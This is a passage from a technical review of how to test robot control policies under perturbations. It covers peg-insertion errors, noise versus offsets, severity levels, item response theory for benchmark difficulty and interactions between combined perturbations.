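Springs in the wrist can correct small errors without any command from the policy. Whitney describes one such device, the remote center compliance, which lets contact forces shift and rotate the peg into alignment. He estimates that an arm approaching at 254 mm/s with an error of 1.3 mm would need to respond at about 50 Hz to correct it actively, too fast for any arm of practical reach. Stiffness and approach speed change how much error the robot tolerates, so a comparison should use the same values for every policy.

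Larger errors require a search. The robot presses the peg lightly against the surface and slides it around until the tip catches the edge of the hole. A fixed spiral can do this without any feedback from the policy, so it makes a better baseline than a straight push. The turns of the spiral must be no further apart than the clearance, or the peg may pass the hole without dropping in. The path length is therefore roughly the search area divided by the clearance, so it grows with the square of the position error.

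### Errors of up to 7.5 mm with an 8 mm hole

*Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Brown, Hollinger and Lee, 2026) tests peg insertion into an 8 mm hole with a clearance of about 0.5 mm. The hole position given to the policy had uniform random errors of up to 1, 2.5, 5 or 7.5 mm. If the clearance is the difference in diameter and there is no chamfer, the peg has to be within about 0.25 mm of the hole's centre. The table shows how each error range affects a robot that moves to the estimated position, assuming independent errors on the two horizontal axes.

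| Error on each axis | Largest error ÷ 0.25 mm margin | Chance that a straight push enters | Chance that the tip overlaps the hole | Path needed to search the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 mm | 4 | 5% | 100% | 8 mm |
| ±2.5 mm | 10 | 0.8% | 100% | 50 mm |
| ±5 mm | 20 | 0.2% | 100% | 200 mm |
| ±7.5 mm | 30 | 0.1% | 83% | 450 mm |

An error of 1 mm is small compared with the hole but four times the margin. Up to ±5 mm, part of the peg's tip always lies over the hole, and the robot may be able to feel the edge after a short movement. At ±7.5 mm, the tip lands entirely on the flat surface in about one in six episodes, and the robot can't feel which direction the hole is in.

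Brown and colleagues compared policies that command positions with hybrid policies, which choose between position and force control separately for each direction of movement. All of them received force readings, so the comparison is about how they control force, not whether they can sense it. In simulation, the peg broke if the force exceeded 10 N. With a position error of up to 7.5 mm, the hybrid policies succeeded in nearly 40% of episodes, about 10 percentage points more than the position-control policies, and broke less than half as many pegs. Each policy ran for 500 episodes in each condition.

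The hybrid policies learned a search similar to one an engineer would design. They kept the peg pressed against the surface by controlling the downward force, and used position control to slide it sideways. The position-control policies repeatedly bumped the peg against the surface and lifted it off. Breakage stayed roughly constant as the position error grew, so most of the additional failures probably occurred because the policy had not found the hole, or had not fully inserted the peg, when the 10-second episode ended.

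Policies can also achieve this by commanding positions and adjusting the controller's stiffness. In simulation, these did about as well as the hybrid policies, which choose between position and force control. On a real arm, the main hybrid method succeeded in 68% of trials at the largest error and position control in 33%. The paper gives both 50 and 100 as the number of trials per condition, but a gap of 35 points is convincing with either. The higher success rate on hardware than in simulation doesn't show whether the real task was harder or easier, because the researchers also doubled the force limit to 20 N, added more variation to training and used only the best of five trained policies.

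Brown and colleagues don't specify whether the position error stays constant during an episode or changes from step to step. A changing error would be easier to handle, because a policy with memory could average it out.

### Finding the hole and getting the peg in

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) varied the position error and the clearance in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. Each trial on their real arm began with a 12 mm peg just above the surface, at a set distance from the hole in a random direction. The policy received this starting point as the hole's position, and the error stayed fixed. The researchers compared a conventional position controller with a learned "reflex" layer that yields to contact, each beneath an insertion policy trained for it. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 trials per condition.

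| Position error | Reflex, 0.1 mm clearance | Conventional, 0.1 mm | Reflex, 0.02 mm clearance | Conventional, 0.02 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100 | 96 | 58 | 22 |
| 2 mm | 100 | 92 | 56 | 18 |
| 5 mm | 96 | 76 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 mm | 84 | 52 | 42 | – |
| 13 mm | 58 | – | – | – |

With the reflex layer, a 9 mm position error at the looser clearance lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, while tightening the clearance with no position error lowered it by 42 points. Without the zero-error row, a reader could blame the position error for failures that the tight fit caused.

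The researchers counted 294 failed trials on the real arm, although the table implies 307. In 285 of them, the peg had gone at least 2.5 mm into the hole and then stuck. The policies were therefore good at finding the hole, and most of the differences between success rates reflect what happened afterwards. In simulation, by contrast, 58% of the conventional controller's failures at 0.02 mm occurred at the rim. The simulated test used smaller errors and a different definition of a rim failure, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, success rates alone would not have shown the difference, and recording the depth at which each peg stops takes little extra work.

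*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of touch more directly by comparing policies trained with and without fingertip force readings. It gave both kinds of policy hole positions that were wrong by a fixed amount of up to 3 mm. In a real hexagonal hole with 0.02 mm clearance, the policy with force readings succeeded in 38 of 45 trials and the one without them in 31, a gap that chance could explain. The policy without force readings succeeded in only 10 of 20 trials with no added error, so the results don't show that the position errors hurt it. The evidence for touch is much stronger in the trials without added error, where the policies with force readings succeeded in 75 of 80 trials across four hole shapes and those without them in 45.

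A simulated experiment shows more clearly how touch corrects the estimate. Ma and colleagues shifted the estimate by 2 mm on each axis and started the peg from 36 positions. After 150 steps, the policy with force readings had moved the peg an average of 4.96 mm closer to the true centre, compared with 1.98 mm for the policy without them. Without force readings, some pegs moved towards the false position.

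In simulated insertions with position errors, policies with force readings succeeded in 91.9% of trials and policies without them in 71.5%. A policy without a force sensor can detect contact because a blocked peg stops short of its commanded position, which may explain the second group's success rate. Four conventional controllers, including fixed spiral and back-and-forth searches, succeeded in only 20% to 29% of trials, although a better-tuned spiral might have done better.

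### Random noise and constant offsets

Random noise in position readings partly cancels, as random command errors do, but a constant offset remains. At 15 readings a second, averaging over one second reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm to about 8 mm ($3/\sqrt{15}$ cm) but leaves a 3 cm offset unchanged. The policy can't detect the offset from these readings alone and needs another source of information, such as a finger touching the part earlier than expected.

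*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error on a robot hand that holds both parts while it puts a cap on a bottle, pushes a plunger into a syringe or caps a marker pen. The policy receives the finger joint angles and a camera system's estimates of the parts' positions, and it has a memory of earlier steps. In simulation, the researchers added either random noise or a constant offset on top of the training level of noise. They also trained a policy that receives only the joint angles, to show how well the hand can do without information about the parts' positions.

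On the Marker task, the ordinary policy's reward was 1280 in the standard simulated conditions, 964 with 3 cm of random noise and 671 with a 3 cm offset. The policy that received only joint angles scored 338. On the Bottle and Syringe tasks, the ordinary policy kept more than 60% of its performance with 3 cm of noise. On the Syringe task, however, large offsets reduced its reward below that of the policy with only joint angles, probably because the ordinary policy had learned to rely on the camera estimate and kept guiding the plunger towards the wrong place.

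Training probably accounts for part of this difference. Pei et al. trained with position noise that changed at every step but no constant offset, so their policies had practice averaging out noise but not handling readings that were consistently wrong. Nguyen et al. and Ma et al. trained with errors that stayed fixed for an episode, and their insertion policies coped with fixed errors several times larger than the clearance.

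Constant offsets are common on real machines because a camera calibration error stays the same until someone recalibrates. *Force-Based Offset Estimation for Keyed Peg-in-Hole Assembly Using Local Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) reports 30 insertions that relied on camera estimates without further correction. Ten failed, eight of them because of position-estimation and calibration errors. A test that draws a new error at every step would miss this problem. A test on one robot with a fixed offset could also miss it, because the policy may happen to tolerate an offset in that direction. Drawing a new offset for each episode and holding it until the episode ends avoids both mistakes.

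Neither kind of error fully represents the effects of a blocked view. When Pei and colleagues partly covered motionless objects, most of the valid position estimates were within 1.5 cm of the unobstructed one, but heavy covering sometimes caused much larger errors or made the system lose the object. These failures tend to occur when the fingers surround the object, which is when accuracy matters most.

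The researchers also replayed successful simulated motions on the real hand. Replay completed 2 of 60 assemblies across the three tasks, compared with 48 of 60 for the policy. This suggests that the tasks need feedback, although the replayed motions had previously succeeded only in simulation. In separate demonstrations, the researchers pushed a bottle cap out of line and pulled a plunger partly out, and the policy corrected both. The camera could track these movements, so the demonstrations tested the policy's response to displaced objects and don't show that it would recover from a false estimate.

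### Errors in the machine's own geometry

A policy can also be given a wrong description of the robot it controls. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to fly drones of many shapes, using a description of each drone's mass and motors. They then introduced errors into this description without changing the drone. Moderate errors in mass had little effect on the success rate, while errors in the motors' positions and orientations lowered it more.

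If the assumed mass is wrong, every motor produces too much or too little thrust by the same factor. The drone climbs or sinks, and the policy can correct this by changing the total thrust. If the assumed position or angle of a motor is wrong, a command meant to lift the drone may also turn it, and the command meant to correct that turn may cause another unintended turn. As with command and image noise, the ranking of these errors depends on the size chosen for each.

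For a robot arm, the corresponding geometric errors include a wrong tool length and a slightly bent gripper. A 1° bend at the base of a 15 cm tool moves its tip 2.6 mm, about ten times the margin of the 8 mm hole. A tester can simulate the bend by changing the tool's angle only in the controller's model.

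## Setting severity and judging how hard a test is

Severity is the size of a perturbation, such as 40 ms of added delay or twice the nominal friction. A tester can set it from measurements on the machine, from data on tolerances and wear, or by increasing it until the policy fails. Each method supports a different conclusion. A large perturbation does not necessarily make a test hard.

### Choosing the size of a perturbation

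Suppose an engineer logs the command delay on the peg-inserting arm for a week and finds that half the delays are below 30 ms, 95% are below 45 ms and 99.9% are below 110 ms. A test at 45 ms covers nearly all of the arm's ordinary operation, and a test at 110 ms also covers its rare long delays. If the policy still works at 45 ms, the engineer has good reason to use it on this arm, but not on an arm with a slower network.

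Engineers can use tolerance data to extend the test to machines that nobody has measured. If a fixture holds the block within 1 mm of its mark, the camera calibration is accurate to 2 mm and the gripper holds the peg to within 0.5 mm, the errors along one axis can add up to 3.5 mm. Independent errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction, so engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.3 mm. A policy that passes at 3.5 mm should tolerate the position error of every machine built to these tolerances, while one that passes only up to 2.3 mm should tolerate that of most of them.

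Realistic severities are harder to set for wear, because few laboratories own the same arm at several ages. In RoboStress, their benchmark of simulated joint errors, Lee and colleagues fitted only the payload scenario to a real arm, but measurements from their two arms allow a rough check on the simulated wear. Execution error averaged 32.9% of the commanded movement on the new arm and 35.0% on the year-old one. In simulation, the worn-joint scenarios raised it by at least 15 percentage points over the clean condition. The simulated wear may well represent far more than a year of use, although the comparison is loose because the simulated errors are in hand movement, the real ones are in joint angles, and the clean condition lacks even a new arm's errors. Failures in the worn-joint scenarios show which mechanical errors a policy is sensitive to, but can't be used to predict when an arm will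 need servicing.

Without any such data, the tester can double the severity until success falls below some level, say 50%, and then try values in between to find each policy's threshold. If one policy fails at 2.6 times nominal friction and another at 4.1 times, the second tolerates more friction. Whether either tolerates enough depends on how much friction the machine will meet, which this method doesn't measure. The tester should also search in both directions, since some walking robots do worse on a surface with more grip.

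In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar search to build a benchmark of 112 simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a small policy of fixed design on 20 demonstrations of each task, then changed the task until the policy's success rate fell in the intended range. In a mug-hanging task, for example, they enlarged the areas where the mug and its rack could start. Tasks needed about four rounds of changes on average, so the designers' own sense of difficulty was a poor guide. The method gives a good spread of success rates, but it doesn't measure how often a mug in a real kitchen would start in the added area.

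Testers often space severity levels evenly in physical units, but equal physical steps may not add equal difficulty. In RoboStress, which has five severity levels, the self-compensating version of $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 95.8% of episodes with every error model switched off. When friction rose during the episode, it succeeded in 65.2% at the mildest level and 60.5% at the most severe. Most of the loss had therefore occurred by the mildest level, where friction was already 1.5 times nominal and the other errors were at their nominal strength.

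### Four meanings of difficulty

Calling a test hard may mean that the condition is far from nominal, that current policies fail it, that simple baselines fail it, or that even the best possible controller would struggle. The table uses invented numbers for four tests of the peg task to show how a test can be hard in one sense but not another. The second column divides each change by the ordinary variation on the machine, so that changes in friction and distance are on a common scale. The other columns give success rates. In the nominal condition, current policies succeed in 96% of episodes. A replayed motion succeeds in 90%, because a sloped edge guides the peg into the hole if the block is up to 1 mm out of place.

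| Invented test | Change ÷ ordinary variation | Current policies (%) | Replay (%) | Reference controller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint friction at 4 times nominal | 6 | 94 | 85 | 99 |
| Camera turned by 5° | 5 | 20 | 90 | 99 |
| Block moved by 3 mm | 3 | 45 | 0 | 98 |
| Peg 0.04 mm thicker, with 0.03 mm of clearance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The friction test is the furthest from nominal but the easiest of the four for current policies, and even replay succeeds in 85% of episodes. Most current policies fail when the camera is turned, but replay ignores the camera and does as well as before. A low score on the camera test therefore shows dependence on the camera angle, but a high score doesn't show that a policy uses feedback. The thicker peg is the smallest change, but it no longer fits, so no policy can pass. The displaced block is the only test that current policies sometimes pass, replay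 never passes and a well-informed controller nearly always passes. This makes it the best of the four for finding out whether a policy uses feedback, even though it ranks third both by distance from nominal and by how often current policies fail.

### Checking that the test can be solved

The tester tunes the reference controller in the last column for the perturbed condition or gives it information the policy lacks, such as the true friction or the exact position of the hole. It runs from the same starting states as the policy, with the same motors, force limits and time limit. If it succeeds from a starting state, the task can be solved from that state. If it fails from some states, the tester can report those separately until someone finds out why.

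One system's failure on a test is weak evidence that the test is impossible. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model that uses up to a minute or two of past camera images as its memory. On a simulated peg-insertion task, it succeeded in 46% of episodes. A comparison system succeeded in only 15.6%, even though it received correct information from the simulator in place of a vision model's output. Humans succeeded in 98%. A tester who saw only the comparison system's result might have discarded the task as nearly impossible, when the difficulty was probably in placing the peg precisely.

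The reference's success can also mislead if it relies on information that no policy could obtain. When the tester gives a policy a false hole position, a reference given the true position shows that the arm can reach the hole, but not that a policy could find it by touch. A controller that predicts ahead can balance a pole under a long delay that may make the task impossible for a policy without memory. A second reference, limited to the policy's own sensors, would settle such cases.

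In *ManiLadder*, each task's demonstrations came from a scripted controller, so even the hardest tasks have a known solution. Gao and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra write a control program for each task from the same 20 demonstrations and up to 20 practice episodes. Its programs stacked six blocks in 100% of test episodes and completed a two-armed task with a Rubik's cube in 84%. The small policy and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in at most 8% of episodes on either task. These two tasks were very hard for policies trained on demonstrations, but far below the limit of what a controller with cameras and joint readings could do.

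### Ceilings and floors

A test that every policy passes cannot separate good policies from bad ones, and neither can a test that every policy fails. Testers call these problems ceiling and floor effects. If each policy gets a pass or a fail, and a share $p$ of them pass, the variance of the results is

$$p(1-p).$$

The variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p) where p is the share of policies that pass, is 0.25 when half the policies pass, 0.09 at 90%, 0.03 at 97% and zero when all or none pass. Similarly, ten policies form 45 pairs, and the test gives different results for 25 of them if five policies pass, 9 if nine pass, and none if all or none pass. An impossible condition is therefore as useless for comparing policies as a trivial one, although its score of zero may look like a dramatic finding.

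However, a high variance doesn't guarantee a useful test. If ten equally good policies each have a 50% chance of passing a single episode, about half will pass and the variance will be close to its maximum, but the differences between them will be due to luck. Over more episodes, their pass rates would converge.

When Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus, they tried to keep scores from bunching near the maximum. They generated 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the rest across the types of change, which left 10,030. This made the benchmark better at separating models, but its scores exaggerate how often an ordinary change of camera or lighting causes a failure. A model that solves 70% of the remaining variants would probably solve more than 70% of the original 14,000. The benchmark also kept variants that no model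 solved, some of which may be impossible.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places policies and tests on one scale. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a policy of ability $\theta$ passes a test as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a policy passes half the time. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability around that point. The table gives this probability for a stronger policy with $\theta = 1$ and a weaker one with $\theta = 0$.

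| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Stronger policy (%) | Weaker policy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1 | −3 | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| Well matched | 1 | 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Well matched and steep | 3 | 0.5 | 82 | 18 | 64 |
| Too hard | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The parameter $a$ describes how well a test separates stronger policies from weaker ones, whatever makes them stronger, whereas the discrimination $D$, used to detect memorised motion, compares a policy with a baseline that has no feedback. A camera-blur test might have a high $a$ because it separates policies with good vision from those with bad vision, but a low $D$ because blur has no effect on a replayed motion.

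*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's work with AI, describes a test's information as the precision it adds at a given ability. For the two-parameter curve this is $a^2p(1-p)$, the variance from before multiplied by the square of the discrimination. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), which applies the theory to coding agents, found that choosing only the most informative tests tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar. It instead picks informative tasks from every band of difficulty.

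In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to robots. They combined 395,092 trials of 44 policies on 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO. A task with both an ordinary and a randomised version counts as two test cases. To check the model, they hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results elsewhere. The predicted mean score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 for predictions based on other policies' results on the same tasks.

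Their scale measures how much difficulty a perturbation adds. In all 69 pairs, the task was harder with a randomised scene. The median increase in difficulty would reduce a 50% success rate to 8% on RoboTwin 2.0, 19% on RoboDojo and 39% on SimplerEnv. The severity of a "randomised" scene therefore varies widely between benchmarks. The same calculation can compare severity levels. In RoboStress, the self-compensating policy's success rate, converted to log-odds, falls about seven times as far between the mildest and most severe payloads as between the mildest and most severe levels of rising friction. This figure is rough because each rate is an average over many tasks.

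Yang and colleagues left out the discrimination parameter $a$. Giving each test case its own value made the predictions worse, probably because 44 policies are too few to estimate so many values. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover a test's parameters well. A tester with five policies should therefore estimate difficulty at most, and treat the estimate as approximate.

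The theory also assumes that one number can describe a policy's ability. Robot policies often break this assumption because developers fine-tune them for particular benchmarks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials but ranks 38th of the 44 policies overall. Yang and colleagues account for this by giving each policy a separate adjustment for each benchmark setting. A robustness test may need similar adjustments for each kind of perturbation, since a policy that succeeds with displaced objects may fail under delay.

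If no policy has ever passed a test, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Yang and colleagues keep it finite with a statistical assumption about how difficulties are usually distributed, so the value for an unsolved task reflects that assumption more than evidence. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for security agents, uses hollow circles for tasks that every agent always solved or no agent ever solved, which is a simple way to warn readers. A tester still needs the reference controller because the fit can't separate an impossible task from a difficult one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists strict scoring, unfamiliarity and noise as other things a fitted difficulty may include.

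### How LIBERO-Plus assigns its five levels

LIBERO-Plus labels its variants from Level 1 to Level 5. Fei and colleagues set these levels by running four models (OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and UniVLA) and counting how many solved each variant, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more displacement or blur. The table gives the rule, along with later results for SimpleMemVLA, which was not one of the four. It leaves out 121 variants that have no level.

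| Level | Solved by | Variants | SimpleMemVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four models | 1,644 | 90.5 |
| 2 | Three | 2,202 | 88.1 |
| 3 | Two | 2,094 | 83.4 |
| 4 | One | 1,886 | 74.3 |
| 5 | None | 2,083 | 56.3 |

The benchmark also has five physical strengths of image noise, labeled L1 to L5 like its difficulty levels. For example, the density of simulated fog rises from 0.5 at L1 to 5.0 at L5. A variant with thin fog can still be at difficulty Level 5 if all four models failed it. Yin and colleagues report difficulty and strength separately. In fog, SimpleMemVLA's success rate fell from 93% at low strength to 80% at medium and 39% at high, which shows what the model can tolerate much more directly than a difficulty level does.

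The levels also depend on the weaknesses of the four models. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the variants with a changed camera, so hardly any of these variants can be in Level 1, however small the camera's movement. Replacing UniVLA with another model would move many of them up or down a level without any change to the scene.

Luck also affects the results, because the official protocol allows one attempt per variant. If the levels also come from single attempts, a variant on which each of the four models has a 30% chance of success would still defeat all four about 24% of the time ($0.7^4$) and be placed in Level 5. Some of SimpleMemVLA's Level 5 successes are probably on variants like this, which are easier than their assigned level.

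### Ratings that depend on the models

Difficulty ratings based on which models fail are partly circular. Fei and colleagues plot their four models' success at each level, and the curves fall, but the average has to fall in steps of 25 points, from 100% at Level 1 to zero at Level 5, because that is how they defined the levels. SimpleMemVLA's results are better evidence, since variants that were hard for the four original models also tended to be hard for a new one.

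Such ratings carry over better to policies similar to the one that produced them. Gao and colleagues divided their tasks into four equal groups by their small policy's success rate, then rated them again. When they collected new demonstrations and retrained the same policy, 96.4% of the tasks stayed in the same group. The figure was 73.3% when they used $\pi_{0.5}$ for the rating and 60.9% when they used GPT-6 Astra's programs. Random labels would agree 25% of the time. The small policy's ratings therefore partly reflect general task difficulty, but they also depend a good deal on what is difficult for policies that learn from demonstrations.

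The ratings also go out of date. Level 5 meant that the four original models had a success rate of zero, but within about a year SimpleMemVLA solved more than half of that level. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy's expected success rate is at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. By this measure, LIBERO was saturated within 12 months. The ordinary tasks in RoboTwin 2.0 were already saturated on release, while the randomised versions took 16 months, so perturbing a task can extend its useful life. Saturation can still come quickly, as the best mean score on the randomised tasks stayed at 46% for over a year and then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

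Some of this ageing may happen without robots getting better in general. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, list "creeping overfitting" as one way a benchmark score can stop representing general ability. As developers repeatedly choose designs that score well on the same tasks, those tasks get easier for new models even if new tasks don't.

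Item response theory reduces the problem because it accounts for which policies failed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues against using average failure rates on these grounds, since a strong model's failure is better evidence of a task's difficulty than a weak model's. When stronger policies arrive, the tester can add their results and refit the scale, whereas a count of failures out of four models can't include a fifth. The original and refitted scales need some policies in common to be comparable.

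Another remedy is to tie the ratings to something other than the models. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task. For robots, the equivalent might be the time a skilled operator needs to complete the perturbed task by remote control. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels by the structure of the task instead of measured failures. They range from single motions, such as picking up an object, to long tasks that require memory. These levels don't change as models improve, but they may not match how hard the tasks are for robots. On RoboDojo, Yang, Goh and colleagues found that six of the eight long-horizon tasks were already below the best policy's ability, while tasks that required precision were around it.

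## Combining perturbations and searching for the worst case

Most of the tests so far change one thing at a time. A working machine can have stiff gears, a slow network and a heavy part all at once, and a policy that tolerates each of these separately may still fail when they are combined.

### Two mild perturbations that fail together

Suppose a controller moves a robot's hand towards a target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance $x$, using a reading that is $\tau$ seconds old:

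$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

The hand settles on the target if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Above that value, its swings keep growing. With $k = 10$ per second, the loop tolerates a delay of up to 157 ms. The table shows the effect of a 100 ms delay and of a scaling fault that makes the hand move at twice the commanded speed, which doubles $k$.

| Delay | Hand speed | $k\tau$ | What the hand does |
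|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 0 | Approaches smoothly |
| 100 ms | Normal | 1.0 | Overshoots, but each cycle is only 22% as large as the one before |
| None | Doubled | 0 | Approaches smoothly and faster |
| 100 ms | Doubled | 2.0 | Swings, with each cycle almost twice as large as the one before |

Doubling the speed halves the delay the loop can tolerate, to 79 ms, but this has no visible effect until a delay occurs. A tester who tried the two faults separately would therefore pass the controller on both, and might even count the doubled speed as an improvement.

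Combining perturbations can also make a task easier. A 200 ms delay alone makes this loop unstable ($k\tau = 2$), but the loop settles if the hand also moves at half speed ($k\tau = 1$).

To decide whether two perturbations interact, the tester needs to predict the combined result if they did not. The tester can add the two losses or multiply the fractions of the score retained under each perturbation. If each perturbation alone leaves 90% of the nominal score, adding gives a prediction of 80% and multiplying gives 81%. If each leaves 50%, the predictions are 0% and 25%. For success rates, multiplying usually makes more sense, because an episode that has already failed for one reason cannot fail again for another.

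### How many runs each design needs

Suppose a tester wants to study six perturbations, each with a nominal setting and four severities. The table compares five designs. All but the last use 20 episodes per condition.

| Design | Conditions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbation at a time | 25 | 500 |
| Full factorial with one severity (each perturbation on or off) | 64 | 1,280 |
| One at a time, plus every pair | 265 | 5,300 |
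| Full factorial with all severities | 15,625 | 312,500 |
| Random sampling, with a new condition for every episode | 500 | 500 |

At a minute per episode on a real robot, testing one perturbation at a time takes a little over eight hours, and the full factorial takes 217 days. A simulator can run many episodes in parallel, but each added perturbation still multiplies the number of combinations by five.

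Random sampling uses the same 500 episodes more efficiently. If every setting is equally likely, each severity of each perturbation occurs in about 100 episodes, compared with 20 in the one-at-a-time design, and each pair of settings occurs in about 20. But the other perturbations vary at the same time, so the tester needs a statistical model to separate their effects. An average episode would also have almost five of the six perturbations active, and many policies would fail in every episode. Leaving each perturbation at its nominal setting in half the episodes avoids this.

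Drawing each perturbation independently can also produce unrealistic combinations. For example, worn gears tend to have both more backlash and different friction. If the tester has logs from real machines, drawing a whole day's measurements together preserves these correlations.

### The 273 configurations of RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues use seven fields to specify each perturbation in their RobustRLlib software. The table shows one of their tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

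| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Dynamics |
| Factor | A push on the torso |
| Mode | Non-stationary, meaning that it changes during the episode |
| Magnitude | 60 N |
| Resampling rule | Random direction, forwards or backwards |
| Schedule | 12 steps in every 250 |
| Seed | A number that reproduces the random draws |

The tester combines perturbations by listing their specifications in order. The order can matter, because adding noise to a command before limiting it gives a different result from adding the noise afterwards. Each specification has its own seeded random stream, so the combination is reproducible.

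The main 220 configurations change one factor at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, at four severity levels (Q1 to Q4). Another 44 compare different kinds of perturbation on Hopper, and the last nine cover combined shifts on two tasks. At least 264 of the 273 configurations therefore involve a single perturbation.

Chen and colleagues ran 20 learning algorithms on the main set, 14 of them designed for robustness. They trained each algorithm from five random seeds and tested every resulting policy in 20 episodes per configuration. The episodes were paired, so all policies faced the same random draws. Half of the configurations are for online algorithms, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings, so the main comparison has about 220,000 episodes.

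The returns are on a common scale where 0 is typically the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or good reference policy. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at Q1 and 5.1 points higher at Q4, and both groups' scores fell as severity increased.

Part of that lead comes from the algorithms the robust methods extend. One family of offline methods beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the algorithm it extends, by only 2.5, a difference that chance could explain. Compared with the algorithms they extend, the two families of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points, and the offline families between −0.1 and 3.8. Some methods also trained for longer than the algorithms they were compared with. ATLA, which trains a policy against an opponent that corrupts its observations, had about five million simulated steps, while ordinary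 PPO had two million.

The lead may narrow partly because the harsher tests go beyond the training conditions. DR-SAC, one of the robust methods, was trained on the walking tasks with gravity, body dimensions and motor strength varying by up to 10%. The Q1 tests change these by exactly 10%, the limit of that range, while the Q4 tests change them by 40%.

The levels are hard to compare across tasks because they measure absolute distance from the nominal value. On a reaching task, a motor at a tenth of its normal strength is at Q3, and one at twice its normal strength is at Q4. An engineer would probably expect the weak motor to cause more trouble.

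In the Hopper tests, a method's intended purpose only partly predicted where it did best. DR-SAC, designed for changes in physics, led the online methods on those changes and also on delayed commands. A version of ATLA with memory, designed for faulty observations, led on those and on faulty commands. The best offline method varied with the kind of perturbation. A buyer concerned about delay therefore has reason to consider methods that aren't advertised for it, although these rankings might differ on another robot.

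### What happened under combined shifts

For the combined tests, Chen and colleagues chose the strongest online algorithm and the strongest offline one. On Hopper, they changed friction, body mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its torques and delayed its commands by one or two control steps. On a task where an arm pushes an object to a goal, they changed the masses, joint damping, motor strength, sensor noise and control rate, and moved the goal.

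With all the perturbations combined, both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores, a larger drop than any single perturbation caused. A delay of only 8 to 16 ms by itself lowered the Hopper score by about two thirds, because a late command can topple a hopping robot. On the pushing task, moving the goal lowered the score by only about a quarter.

These results show that the algorithms cope poorly with several changes at once, but they aren't evidence that the changes interact. Changes in physics lowered Hopper's score even more than delay did, so they alone must have left less than about a third of its nominal score. If the two effects were independent, multiplying the fractions of the score kept under each would predict a combined score of about a ninth of nominal or less.

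Some of the pushing conditions may also be close to impossible. The arm's links could be up to 32 times their normal mass and the joint damping up to 1,800 times its normal value, while the motors could be at 18% of normal strength.

Combining perturbations is also a good reason to record more than task success. In a simulated drawer-opening task with physical conditions outside the training range, two policies each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, so success rate alone would not have distinguished them. The policy trained with a penalty for straining its joints stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, while the other exceeded it in every episode.

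### Measuring interactions between pairs

Fei and colleagues measured how perturbations interact for the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT. They tested six of the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition.

For perturbations $i$ and $j$, the test has four conditions: neither, only $i$, only $j$, and both. Imagine running each condition equally often and keeping only the successful episodes. If $p_i$ is the share of these successes that had perturbation $i$, $p_j$ the share that had $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the share that had both, the measure is

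$$\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j.$$

A negative value means that the policy succeeds less often under both perturbations together than the product of the separate retentions predicts. For changed background and camera position, the success rates are 97.1% with neither change, 85.75% with only the new background, 57.3% with only the moved camera and 37.7% with both. These sum to 277.85, so $p_{ij} = 37.7/277.85 = 0.136$, $p_i = 0.444$ and $p_j = 0.342$, which gives $\Delta_{ij} = -0.016$.

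That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the table instead gives the predicted and observed success rates for five pairs of perturbations. The predicted rate for a pair is the product of the success rates under each perturbation alone, divided by the unperturbed success rate.

| Pair | First alone (%) | Second alone (%) | Predicted together (%) | Observed together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
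| Background and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and image noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 82.1 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera and robot pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
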